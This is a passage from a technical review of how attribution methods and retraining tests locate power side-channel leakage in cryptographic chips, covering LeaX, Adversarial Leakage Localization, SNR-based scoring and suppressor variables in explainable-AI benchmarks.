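The DPA_v4 result can't show which samples the original network used, because only the map being tested connects the result to that network. The convolutional network retrained on the chosen map always did better than the one retrained on the rejected map, and Lei and Wressnegger concluded that the model learns the leakage mainly from samples near 850. But the same S-box output leaks in three places. If the original network had used only one of the other two and the map had wrongly marked 850, a new network could still have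 learned to read the value at 850 and scored just as well.

A failed retraining is also ambiguous, because cutting out samples puts distant parts of the trace next to each other, and a convolutional network designed for the full trace may perform poorly on the result. Lei and Wressnegger averaged each attack over 100 shuffled repetitions, but do not report training each network more than once.

Lei and Wressnegger take their reason for retraining from image recognition. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar input rather than lost information.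 Lei and Wressnegger likewise argue that without retraining, nobody can tell whether a change in performance comes from the missing samples or from the alteration itself.

This argument is weaker for traces because the occlusion studies by Schamberger and by Yap and colleagues found that trained networks can tolerate having many samples replaced with neutral values.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that retraining also has a drawback, because the network being tested is no longer the one that the map explains. They thought the test was still meaningful, because if accuracy drops after removal and retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network. That reasoning applies to removing inputs, whereas LeaX keeps the marked samples and uses success as the evidence.

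Lei and Wressnegger chose to keep samples because leaks can be redundant. A network retrained without a marked sample could learn another copy of the same leak, and the marked sample would then seem unimportant.

Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels, and found that this distinguished poorly between attribution methods. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, dispute that finding, arguing that it came from comparing signed maps with unsigned ones. In one test on handwritten digits, they kept 10 per cent of the pixels and retrained. Accuracy was 78.6 per cent with random pixels, 94.4 per cent with those chosen by plain gradients and 99.0 per cent with those chosen by integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. They take this as support for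 the test partly because theory also favours integrated gradients, but agreement with theory is a rather weak check.

Cai and colleagues propose staying closer to the original network by freezing its hidden layers and retraining only the last one, so that the network cannot reorganise features it did not use before. LeaX trains a separate network for each set of kept samples.

LeaX does avoid one known flaw of retraining tests, which *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes. On photographs, the removed pixels differ from image to image, so a retrained network can learn to recognise the class from the pattern of gaps. LeaX removes the same samples from every trace, so the gaps carry no information about the secret.

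The distinction between the information a feature carries and a model's use of it was known before LeaX. According to *GANMEX* (2020), retraining scores mainly indicate how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, because they come from a series of newly trained networks. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats explaining a model and finding informative features as separate goals. An applicant wants to know why a model made its prediction, while a scientist studying gene activity wants to find the features that truly matter. A hardware designer shares the scientist's goal, since a sample that reveals the secret needs fixing whether or not a particular network used it. Take and Retrain is a sensible test for that goal.

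*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, considers retraining one of the more defensible general tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, though the computation it requires has limited it to small-scale use. No reply to LeaX seems to have appeared in 2026, and Gammell and colleagues left it out of their comparison of methods for locating leakage, so there is no independent score to compare with Lei and Wressnegger's own.

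## Ten methods scored on planted leaks and six recorded datasets

Most earlier comparisons between attribution maps and SNR curves were made by eye. Gammell and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) instead scored ten methods numerically, including one of their own. They started with artificial data in which they had planted the informative inputs, then used six public datasets of recordings from implementations of AES, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Like Lei and Wressnegger, they wanted to show hardware designers where a chip leaks, so for their purposes a map is worse if it omits a leak, even one that the network it explains never used.

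### Pairs that reveal the label only together

The artificial data contain one feature that carries no information about the label and D pairs of features. The exclusive-or of each pair reveals the label, but neither feature does so alone, as with a secret split into two shares by masking. A correct map ranks all the paired features above the uninformative one. Increasing D adds more copies of the same information, as happens when a chip handles its shares at many moments.

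One might expect extra copies to make the leak easier to find. For the older methods they make it harder, and Gammell and colleagues explain this with conditional mutual information, which measures how much one feature adds to what other features already reveal. Let H(Y | X_S) be the uncertainty about the label Y, in bits, that remains when the features in a set S are known. The information that feature t adds is

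I(Y; X_t | X_S) = H(Y | X_S) − H(Y | X_S, X_t)

The number of bits a single paired feature adds depends heavily on S. The table shows this for a label that is one random bit, where the exclusive-or of each pair gives the right label 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors.

| Number of pairs, D | Nothing else known | Only its partner known | All other features known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
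| 2 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.019 |

A feature on its own gives no information about the secret, so any statistic computed on one sample at a time, such as the SNR of the unmasked secret, fails for every D. With ten pairs, a feature also adds little when all the others are known, because the other nine pairs have already reduced the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.084 bits. The tenth pair reduces it only to 0.065 bits, and removing either of its features undoes that reduction.

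Single-sample occlusion matches the conditions of the last column because it removes one sample and leaves the others in place. A gradient also describes a change to one sample with the rest held fixed. With a perfect network, 0.019 bits would still identify the feature, since the uninformative one adds exactly zero. But a trained network has some accidental sensitivity to every input, and once the scores of the informative features fall to that level, their order is largely due to chance.

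Hiding samples in pairs, as Schamberger did, only postpones the problem, because a network with ten copies still has eight left.

Redundancy also affects what a network learns. If it can predict the label well from six of the ten pairs, learning the other four lowers the cross-entropy only slightly, so the network may not learn them. An attribution map that is blank at those four then describes the network correctly, but a designer who relied on the map would leave four leaks in place. The toy test doesn't distinguish this case from one where the network uses a pair and the method fails to show it.

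### Erasing samples under a budget

Gammell and colleagues designed their own method, Adversarial Leakage Localization, to handle redundant leaks. It trains a classifier to predict the secret from a trace with some of its samples erased. At the same time, it trains a noise distribution, which gives each sample a probability of being erased, to make the classifier fail.

For each trace, the method randomly selects samples to erase, using the current erasure probabilities, and gives the classifier what remains. It adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss and the erasure probabilities to increase it. A budget limits the total amount of erasing, since otherwise the probabilities would rise until everything was erased. Erasure therefore concentrates on the samples whose removal most increases the loss. The erasure probabilities at the end of training are the map.

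The link to mutual information is short. Let K be the random set of samples that survive. A classifier that makes the best possible prediction from any set of survivors has an average cross-entropy, in bits, of

H(Y | X_K, K) = H(Y) − I(Y; X_K | K)

H(Y) does not depend on the noise, so a higher classifier loss means the surviving samples contain less information. The method searches for the allocation of the budget that removes the most information about the secret.

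Random erasure helps because it sometimes removes the other copies. In the example with ten pairs, suppose each feature survives with a probability of 0.3. Both features in a pair then survive 9 per cent of the time, and usually no more than one of the other nine pairs is intact. Keeping a particular feature instead of erasing it adds about 0.064 bits on average, over three times the 0.019 bits it added when everything else was present. The gain is still far below 0.278 bits, mainly because the feature's partner is missing 70 per cent of the time.

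The size of the budget matters for the same reason. If the noise can erase very little, nearly all the copies survive, and losing one barely affects the classifier. But if it can erase nearly everything, the classifier has few surviving pairs to learn from.

In the toy test, Adversarial Leakage Localization kept working at values of D up to 64 times larger than the older methods could handle. This is strong evidence that redundancy made the older methods fail in this test, though Gammell and colleagues designed the test to show that.

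The method does this by training its own classifier, so it doesn't explain an existing network. Like the network that Strieder and Pfanz trained on occluded traces, this classifier has to predict from many different subsets of samples, so training encourages it to learn copies that an ordinary network could ignore.

### How large a leak has to be

An earlier version of the method, called AdvMask, appeared in 2024 in *Power side-channel leakage localization through adversarial training of deep neural networks*. It blends noise into the samples instead of erasing them:

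x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ ε

Here ε is random noise and m is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per sample, shared by all traces. A sample stays nearly intact when its entry in m is near 0 and becomes almost pure noise when its entry is near 1. A penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of m limits the noise, instead of a fixed budget. After training, m serves as the map.

The 2024 experiments compared AdvMask with SNR and Gradient Visualization on simulated traces, where the position and strength of every leak were known. The basic dataset has 50,000 traces of 128 samples each, and only the middle sample leaks. Each trace is the sum of random Gaussian noise and a fixed pattern that represents the operations the chip performs every time. The leaking sample also includes a term proportional to the number of ones in the S-box output. The total variance is the same at every sample, so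 picking the sample that varies most would not reveal the leak.

The experimenters varied α, the proportion of the leaking sample's variance that comes from the secret. This converts directly into an SNR:

SNR = α / (1 − α)

AdvMask began to find the leak when α was about 0.01, an SNR of roughly 0.01, and the SNR curve could detect similarly small leaks. Gradient Visualization failed until α reached 0.2, which corresponds to an SNR of 0.25, the same as that of the idealised unprotected chip described earlier. In these simulations, Gradient Visualization therefore missed leaks that a simple statistic could find easily.

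The 2024 paper suggests that the noise in AdvMask's training may prevent the classifier from memorising its training traces. This fits Masure and colleagues' finding that ghost peaks faded when they stopped training earlier. But stopping at the wrong moment cannot fully explain why Gradient Visualization failed on weak leaks, because the experimenters recorded maps throughout training and, for each of the two network methods, kept the map that best matched the known leak. An evaluator of a real chip could not select maps this way.

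They measured the match in two ways. The first score is how far the leaking samples rise above the average non-leaking sample, in standard deviations of the non-leaking samples. The second is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of marked samples that leak, and recall is the share of leaking samples the map marks. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for marking a sample changes. An area of 1 means every leaking sample ranks above every non-leaking sample.

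The 20 per cent figure comes from one kind of network and one amount of data. The convolutional network averaged its features over the whole trace at the end, which discards their absolute positions, so it had to recognise the leaking sample from the fixed pattern of samples around it. The researchers also used the same network and optimiser settings for both methods, and had tuned those settings informally. They wrote that the experiments "do not conclusively demonstrate" that AdvMask is better, and that a fair comparison would require tuning each method separately and testing a wider range of networks.

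### More leaks, with and without masking

Another experiment kept the traces at 128 samples but varied how many of them leaked. The SNR curve was unaffected because it is computed separately for each sample. AdvMask got slightly worse as more samples leaked. Gradient Visualization got much worse and missed a substantial proportion of the leaks once 64 or more samples leaked. Half the variance at each leaking sample came from the secret, so none would have been hard to find by itself.

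There is no masking here, so the leaking samples are redundant as in the toy test, but without the exclusive-or. The researchers give the same explanation: an ordinary classifier can predict the secret accurately from a few of these samples, whereas the noise in AdvMask gradually spoils the samples the classifier currently uses and forces it to learn others. They also cite earlier evidence that networks can fail to use informative inputs. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture rather than shape, and networks can fail to learn an exclusive-or relation when a linear one is available. The second finding matters for chips with faulty masking, because a network that can predict the secret from an unmasked leak may never learn to combine the shares.

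The masked simulations planted a random mask and the masked S-box output at separate samples. Because both network methods had trouble with this harder task, the researchers doubled the number of traces to 100,000 and lengthened the network's filters from 11 samples to 51. The SNR of the unmasked secret revealed no leaking samples at any setting. Given enough leaking samples, Gradient Visualization generally found some but not all of them. AdvMask consistently found most or all of them when there were at least six.

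Extra leaks made the gradient map worse in the unmasked simulations and better in the masked ones. These results are compatible because a network that combines shares must first learn that they belong together, and more copies make that easier. Once it has learned enough copies to predict well, the rest are unnecessary. An attribution method may therefore fail on a masked chip with few leaks because the network learns nothing, while it fails on a chip with many leaks because the network can predict well without using them all.

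The SNR curve deteriorated quickly as the random shifts of the traces grew, but both network methods still detected most of the leaking samples. This agrees with what Masure and colleagues saw on shifted ASCAD traces.

AdvMask did less well outside the simulations. On DPA_v4, with the masks known, its map mostly agreed with the SNR curve. On the variable-key ASCAD traces, it produced many false alarms and a few misses, and the result depended heavily on when training stopped. Without planted leaks, the researchers had no way to tell when to stop, so they again chose among maps by how well each agreed with SNR.

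The ASCAD reference in this 2024 experiment averaged the SNR curves of four values, the two output pairs from the original analysis. It left out the masked S-box input and its mask, which networks trained on these traces use, as Schamberger and Yap and their colleagues found. Some of the false alarms may therefore have been real leaks, although memorisation probably explains others, since false alarms increased as the classifier overfitted. By 2026 Gammell and colleagues were using the revised list of eight values.

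### Rank correlation with the SNR reference

On recorded traces nobody knows every leaking sample, so the main score in the 2026 comparison is agreement with an SNR reference. Gammell and colleagues use rank correlation, which replaces the heights of two curves with their ranks and measures how well the ranks agree. It is 1 if the two curves put the samples in the same order, 0 on average if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For N samples without ties, the formula is

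ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (N · (N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a sample's two ranks. Ranks are a sensible choice because the heights have no common scale. A gradient, an erasure probability and a ratio of variances are different kinds of number.

| Traces | Gradient Visualization | Adversarial Leakage Localization |
|---|---|---|
| ASCAD fixed key, masked | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| ASCAD variable key, masked | 0.27 | 0.60 |
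| AES_HD, unprotected | 0.07 | 0.22 |

On all three sets of traces, the new method agrees much better with the reference, which is an advantage for a designer looking for leaks. This does not necessarily mean that Gradient Visualization describes its networks badly, as an example with five samples shows.

Suppose the SNR reference ranks five samples 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, with 5 the highest. The network ignores the second sample, perhaps because it repeats what the first one reveals, and relies on the others in the same order as the reference. An accurate attribution map then ranks the samples 5, 1, 4, 3, 2. The ignored sample drops three places and the three samples below it each rise one, so the squared differences are 0, 9, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 12. The rank correlation is 1 − 72/120, or 0.4 out of a possible 1, even though the map describes the network correctly.

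The length of a recorded trace creates another difficulty, because every sample counts equally. Zaid and colleagues found leakage in AES_HD between samples 950 and 1,050, about 100 of the 1,250 samples. If the other 1,150 do not leak, their order in the reference is mostly chance, and no map can be expected to reproduce it. A map that ranked the 100 leaking samples perfectly and the rest at random would have an expected rank correlation of

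1 − (1,150 / 1,250)³ ≈ 0.22

This happens to equal the new method's score. A seemingly poor result on AES_HD can therefore come from a very good map, although the match does not prove that the new method's map is perfect, since many other maps would also score 0.22. Reordering the 100 leaking samples among themselves would hardly change the score, so we can also learn almost nothing from it about which leaks a method ranks as most important.

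Gradient Visualization's 0.07 is too low for this calculation to explain. A map that got the 30 strongest samples right and ranked the rest at random would score about the same. That would be consistent with a network that uses only part of the leaking region. Yap and colleagues' network could find the key in AES_HD from a single sample, and Zaid and colleagues had already noticed that their gradient did not match the SNR on these traces.

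The ASCAD scores are easier to interpret. The published traces are short windows chosen because they contain leakage, so a larger share of the samples has a meaningful place in the ranking. A map that ranked the top 40 per cent of the samples correctly and the rest at random would score 0.79.

The reference itself is still uncertain, and Gammell and colleagues do not regard it as genuine ground truth. They also used it to choose the window sizes for the occlusion methods, so those methods had information that an evaluator without the masks would not have. The scores for occlusion with windows are therefore optimistic, and comparing them with the score for Gradient Visualization, which has no window to choose, favors occlusion.

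### Revealing samples to a classifier

Gammell and colleagues also tested the rankings on a trained network, much as Hettwer, Gehrer and Güneysu did in 2019 by restoring samples. In the forward occlusion test, the whole trace starts occluded, and the experimenters reveal the samples in order, starting with the one the map ranks highest. They average the rank of the correct value in the network's predictions over the test. A low score is good because it means the map's top samples soon allowed the network to predict the secret.

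The reverse test starts with the samples ranked lowest in the map. A high score is good here, because a network given only unimportant samples should stay close to guessing for as long as possible.

The forward and reverse tests penalise different faults. Suppose the mask leaks equally at samples A and B, the masked output leaks equally at C and D, and a map ranks A and C at the top and B and D at the bottom. In the forward test, the network can predict the secret as soon as it receives A and C, so the map scores well. In the reverse test, a network that has learned all four samples receives B and D first and can already predict the secret from them, so the map scores badly. If the network has learned only A and C, the map scores well in both tests.

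On the forward test, the gradient methods did about as well as Adversarial Leakage Localization. On the variable-key ASCAD traces they did better, with an average rank of 96.8 against 104 (lower is better, and guessing among 256 values would give about 128). On the same traces, however, Adversarial Leakage Localization had more than twice the gradient methods' rank correlation with the SNR reference.

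The network used in the test helps to explain this reversal. It is an ordinary supervised classifier with the same architecture, training procedure and hyperparameters as the networks that the older methods interpret, so it is likely to rely on many of the samples that the gradient maps marked. The map from Adversarial Leakage Localization comes from a classifier that was trained with random erasures and may have learned leaks that the test network does not use. Revealing those leaks early would not improve the test network's predictions, even if the leaks are real.

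In the five-sample example, a map that copies the SNR reference's ranking exactly reveals the ignored sample second, which wastes a step. The accurate attribution map reveals that sample last. Although its rank correlation with the reference is only 0.4, it would therefore do at least as well as the exact copy in the forward test, and usually better.

The forward scores suggest that the gradient maps are faithful to their networks but incomplete as maps of the chip, though this evidence is indirect. Two networks with the same design and training settings can still learn different leaks, as the small fixed-key networks in the occlusion studies may have done. A direct test of faithfulness would have to occlude the inputs to the same network that produced the map. The forward test also provides little information about the lower part of a map, since a few well-chosen samples can account for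 most of the improvement, and during the early steps the network receives traces that are almost entirely occluded.

Even so, the two scores together are more useful than either one. On the variable-key traces, Gradient Visualization's forward score shows that the samples near the top of its ranking were valuable to a network of the same kind, although its rank correlation alone would suggest that the method had failed.

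### Where simple statistics did as well

The comparison also included a random ranking and three statistics that need no network. The first is SNR. The second, the sum of squared differences, adds the squared gaps between the class averages at each sample. The third, correlation power analysis, uses the kind of correlation curve that Hettwer and colleagues used.

On the datasets with first-order leakage, these statistics matched or beat the networks. This is expected, because each leaking sample reveals the secret by itself and there are no shares to combine. Each statistic is also computed separately for every sample, so one copy of a leak can't mask another. SNR's success is partly due to how the methods were scored, though. On an unprotected chip the reference is also an SNR curve, so the score mostly measures whether two estimates of the same quantity agree. Still, the results give a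 designer little reason to train a network just to locate leakage in an unprotected chip with well-aligned traces.

Correlation power analysis scored 0.52 on the fixed-key ASCAD traces, slightly above the 0.48 of Gradient Visualization. This is surprising because the statistic does not use the masks, so it should fail on a masked chip. Hettwer and colleagues had seen nothing useful in a correlation curve for ASCAD, and Benadjila and colleagues had found no first-order leakage of the third byte.

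A rank correlation can detect differences that are spread over hundreds of samples and too faint to see in a plot. These differences might come from very weak first-order leakage at the samples where the shares leak, for instance because the electrical effects of the two shares overlap slightly. They might also come from the plaintext, which the chip does not keep secret. Under a single fixed key, every plaintext byte corresponds to exactly one S-box output, so a statistic aimed at the output can also respond to leakage from the plaintext. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

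A method can reach a rank correlation of about 0.5 on these traces without finding how the shares combine, so the 0.48 for Gradient Visualization is weak evidence that its map shows the masked leakage. Masure and colleagues' template attack is better evidence, because it recovered the key using only the samples with the highest gradients, which no attack could do with samples from a single share.

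## Samples that do not leak but help the prediction

Networks can predict much better by using suppressor variables, which are samples that do not leak but help cancel noise. Scores based on an SNR reference count every mark away from the SNR peaks as an error, including marks on these samples. This is the main reason not to treat the SNR as ground truth for which samples a network uses.

### A useful input with an SNR of zero

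Suppose the secret z is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a network receives two inputs:

x1 = z + d

x2 = d

where d is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of 1. A network that sees only x1 can guess z from its sign, and the guess is right 84% of the time. A network that sees only x2 can do no better than a coin toss. But x1 − x2 = z, so a network that sees both inputs can always be right.

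The SNR of x1 is 1, because the class averages are +1 and −1 and the noise has a variance of 1. The SNR of x2 is zero, and no other statistic computed on x2 alone would distinguish the classes, because x2 has the same distribution in both. Yet the score x1 − x2 has a derivative of 1 with respect to x1 and −1 with respect to x2, so a gradient map gives the two inputs equal weight. The map is correct, because the network responds equally strongly to both.

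An input unrelated to z can help to predict it by revealing the noise in another input. When x1 is 0.3, the noise must be −0.7 (if z is +1) or 1.3 (if z is −1), and x2 shows which. Alone, x1 provides about 0.49 of the one bit needed to know z, and x2 provides the other 0.51 once x1 is known. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this in causal terms. Both z and d influence x1, which makes x1 a "collider", and two independent causes become related once their common effect is known.

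Attribution methods treat x2 very differently. In the table, the network's score for the correct class is z · (x1 − x2).

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy lost when the input is replaced by its average | 50 points | 16 points |
| Input times gradient, signs removed before averaging | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Input times gradient, averaged with signs | 1 | 0 |

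The last two rows use the same formula and differ only in the averaging. x2 counts in favour of the correct class on half the traces and against it on the other half, so its signed scores cancel in the average. Hettwer, Gehrer and Güneysu kept the signs when averaging their LRP and occlusion maps, while Masure and colleagues removed the signs from their gradients. Some of the disagreement between saliency and the other two methods in the 2019 comparison could therefore come from suppressors that only saliency showed, though nobody seems to have checked this.

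### The sample before the leak

Gammell and colleagues found the same effect in simulated AES traces, and its cause there also occurs in real measurements. Their simulated traces have 101 samples. Each sample is the sum of a component that depends on the data the chip is handling, a component that depends on the operation it is performing, and random noise, all with a default variance of 1.

The generator first picks a sequence of operations from 32 kinds. The sequence is the same for every trace, so the second component is a fixed pattern. For each trace, the generator then draws a random key byte and a random plaintext byte and computes the S-box output. The chip handles this output at one position, which is also the same for every trace, and handles a fresh random byte at all other positions. The first component follows the number of ones in the byte the chip is handling. The generator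 does not use masking.

The last step is low-pass filtering, which smooths the trace. If x_t is the value at sample t before smoothing, the recorded value is

y_t = β · y_{t−1} + (1 − β) · x_t

where β sets the strength of the filter. Real traces are smoothed in a similar way by the measuring equipment, and by the circuit itself, because power consumption cannot change instantaneously.

Let s be the sample at which the chip handles the S-box output. Rearranging the formula gives

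x_s = (y_s − β · y_{s−1}) / (1 − β)

The sample before the leak, y_{s−1}, is independent of the S-box output because the chip has not handled that value yet. But smoothing carries some of the random variation in y_{s−1} into the leaking sample, y_s. A network that has both samples can undo the smoothing exactly and so remove this variation.

The SNRs that follow from this recipe show how much the subtraction is worth.

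| Filter strength β | SNR at the sample before the leak | SNR at the leaking sample | SNR at the sample after it | SNR of the leaking sample after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.875 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.992 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 1 |

With the strongest filter, the leaking sample is nearly useless by itself, but it becomes over a hundred times more informative when the network subtracts the neighbouring sample from it.

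A perfect model of these traces would have non-zero derivatives at only two samples, the leaking one and the one before it. The derivative at the earlier sample would be β times as large. The model would not use the sample after the leak, which carries information about the secret but is only a noisier copy of the leaking sample. The SNR curve is zero before the leak and above zero after it, so a map that described this perfect model exactly would disagree with this reference on both sides of the leak.

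Gammell and colleagues ran Adversarial Leakage Localization at eight filter strengths from 0 to 0.992. The map always peaked at the leaking instruction, and the marks spread to samples on both sides as the filter grew stronger. The researchers attribute the marks after the leak to remnants of the secret and those before it to noise removal. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the generator supplied new traces throughout training and five runs gave nearly the same map.

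The marks also extended to samples well before the leak, which a perfect model with the whole trace would not need. This is probably because the method keeps erasing samples during training, and when the immediate neighbour is missing, the sample before it is the next best source of information about the noise. Gammell and colleagues show only their own method's maps for these traces, so we cannot tell whether an ordinary network would learn the subtraction or whether an older method would show it.

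The paper calls a sample non-leaky only if it adds no information about the secret, whatever other samples are known. Under this definition, the sample before the leak is leaky. The definition has to be this broad to cover masked chips, where neither share reveals anything about the secret on its own. But the paper's main score for recorded traces is agreement with an SNR reference, which gives no credit for suppressors. A method that found every leaky sample under the paper's definition would therefore score lower for including them.

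A suppressor next to a leak does little harm when someone compares two plots by eye, since a designer would look up the same instruction. A suppressor far from any leak could be more misleading. For instance, if a slow disturbance affected the whole recording, a network could estimate it from samples hundreds of positions away from the leak.

### The warning from brain recordings

The literature on suppressors goes back to the 1940s, but much of the recent discussion starts from neuroscience. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) presents the two-input example with brain activity as the signal and a heartbeat as a possible source of the noise. One channel records both, the other records only the noise, and the best linear classifier weights them equally.

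The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two classes have averages of +1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and zero in the second. The noise in the two channels has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This raises the correlation between its output and the class from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues conclude that one can infer from non-zero weights on both channels only that at least one of them contains the signal.

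Their third example is the closest to a power trace. A classifier has to distinguish brain activity evoked by a stimulus from resting activity, using measurements taken before and after the stimulus. It may give both measurements large weights because the difference between them is informative, even though the earlier one cannot contain the response to the stimulus. Similarly, if an attribution map marks a moment in a power trace before the chip has computed a value, that value cannot be leaking there, although the bytes used to compute it might be.

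Haufe and colleagues contrast two users of such models. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which parts of the brain produce a function. Someone building a device that lets paralysed patients communicate needs accurate predictions and can use any channel that improves them. The models' weights are useful for building the device but can mislead the surgeon.

For linear models they offer a remedy, which converts the weights w into a pattern a that shows how strongly the signal is present in each channel:

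a = Cov(x) · w

where Cov(x) is the table of variances and covariances of the inputs. In the two-input example, x1 has a variance of 2, x2 has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 1. With weights of 1 and −1, the pattern is 2 − 1 = 1 for x1 and 1 − 1 = 0 for x2. The suppressor disappears.

### Which attribution methods mark a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular attribution methods do with a more general version of the example. Both inputs contain Gaussian noise, with standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of c, and only the first contains the signal. The weights of the best possible classifier are in the ratio

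w2 / w1 = −c · s1 / s2

The suppressor gets no weight if the noise in the two inputs is uncorrelated. Its weight grows as the correlation becomes stronger and as its own noise becomes smaller relative to that of the informative input. In the two-input example, c, s1 and s2 are all 1.

| Method | What it measures | Weight on the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope on a path from a neutral input | Yes |
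| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted near one input | Yes |
| SHAP | Average contribution over all combinations of inputs | Yes |
| Pixel flipping, permutation importance | Loss of performance when an input is removed or shuffled | Yes |
| Haufe and colleagues' pattern | Covariance between an input and the output | No |
| FIRM | Variation of the average output with one input | No |

The methods that give the suppressor no weight all use statistics of the training data, including the correlations between inputs. Wilming and colleagues point out that keeping only the top-ranked inputs cannot fix the other methods, because a suppressor may rank first.

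The table includes pixel flipping because researchers use it to test attribution maps as well as to make them. Hettwer and colleagues' test, which replaced the top-ranked samples with noise, works on the same principle. If a network uses a suppressor, ranking that sample highly improves a map's score in such a test but lowers it in a comparison with SNR, although both are standard ways to check a map.

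The remedies don't work on masked chips. Wilming and colleagues adopt the rule that an input can be important only if it depends statistically on the target. This rule excludes each share of a masked secret, because no single share is statistically dependent on the secret. FIRM and the covariance pattern would also give both shares a score of zero. FIRM would do so because a perfect model's average output given one share is the same whatever that share is, since the other share is random. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their rule applies to one input at a time and that they did not study interactions.

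A share and a suppressor can look alike because each is independent of the secret and becomes useful only in combination with another sample. However, the chip computes a share to process the secret, so an analyst who knows the masks can find it. The noise that a suppressor measures need not correspond to any value in the computation.

### Images and tables with planted features

Other researchers have built test data with known informative inputs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used a linear problem with 64 inputs, defined the important ones as those that depend on the target, and found that many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

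*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended this approach to images and to problems that a linear model cannot solve. Each image combines a foreground pattern, which determines the class, with background noise. Some versions smooth the background, which makes neighbouring pixels correlated. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) explains that a pixel outside the pattern then becomes a suppressor if smoothing correlates it with a pixel inside. Smoothing is the two-dimensional counterpart of Gammell and colleagues' low-pass filter. A version with unsmoothed noise serves as a comparison. If an attribution method marks more pixels outside the pattern when the background is smoothed, the additional marks count against it.

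In one family of these images, the pattern scales the background up or down instead of being added to it. If the background has a mean of zero, the class averages are zero everywhere, so the SNR would be flat even at the informative pixels.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) used the XAI-TRIS benchmark to test a remedy called PatternLocal in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. PatternLocal takes a linear approximation of the network near one input, from LIME, SHAP or a gradient, and converts its weights into a pattern much as Haufe and colleagues did for linear models. It consistently outperformed other methods on the benchmark and reduced the attribution given to suppressors. Because the benchmark's score rewards what PatternLocal was designed to do, the result supports using it to find informative inputs, but is weaker evidence that its maps describe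 the network.

A planted feature can also make a method look better than it is when the informative inputs are the conspicuous ones. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution methods respond to structural properties of an input as well as to its information about the target. The simulations used to test AdvMask gave every sample the same total variance, which guarded against one form of this problem.

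*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) reviews several other designs. In one, researchers pasted objects onto photographs of scenes and gave each picture two labels, one for the object and one for the scene. A good attribution map should highlight different regions depending on which label the network predicts. In another, each picture is a mosaic of patches from several classes, and the score measures how much of the map falls on patches of the predicted class. A third replaces the trained network with a hand-written set of rules, so the reasons for each output are known exactly. This works only for attribution methods that need nothing more than the model's inputs and outputs.

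FunnyBirds, by Hesse and colleagues, consists of computer-generated birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak and wings. The experimenter removes one part, draws the bird again without it and measures how the network's output changes:

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

This change is the reference value for part j. The experimenter controls how the birds are drawn, so removing a wing leaves a plausible bird without a wing rather than a grey patch where the wing was. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in the nine attribution methods they tested.

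They knew of no earlier framework of this kind for time series. Side-channel researchers had been simulating traces with planted leaks since 2018, but their references mark where the information is. The FunnyBirds reference is based on what the network does, so it gives weight to any suppressor the network uses. In the two-input example, setting x2 to zero changes the score x1 − x2 by the full value of x2.

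This reference uses the same formula as occlusion, so an occlusion method that removes the same parts in the same way would score perfectly by construction. The reference also undervalues redundant parts, as single-sample occlusion does.

### False positive or faithful report

Some researchers count weight on a suppressor as a false positive because it can mislead people who use the map. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a pathologist who, told that a region of a tissue image is important, will naturally assume that it has something to do with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor has no effect on the target in the real world, so advice based on it would be useless. A model that gives weight to an attribute may also be removing that attribute's influence from other inputs, which is the reverse of what it seems to be doing.

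*Feature salience* reports that faithfulness tests give higher scores to attributions that mark suppressors, and concludes that such tests are not viable for purposes such as detecting shortcuts. Much of this work comes from one circle of researchers. Stefan Haufe is an author of the 2013 paper on brain recordings, the 2023 analysis and PatternLocal, so these papers do not provide fully independent support for the definition they share.

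Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue instead that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour rather than the process that generated the data, even if the model relies on spurious correlations. On this view, a map that left out x2 would be wrong, because the network's accuracy would fall from 100% to 84% without x2.

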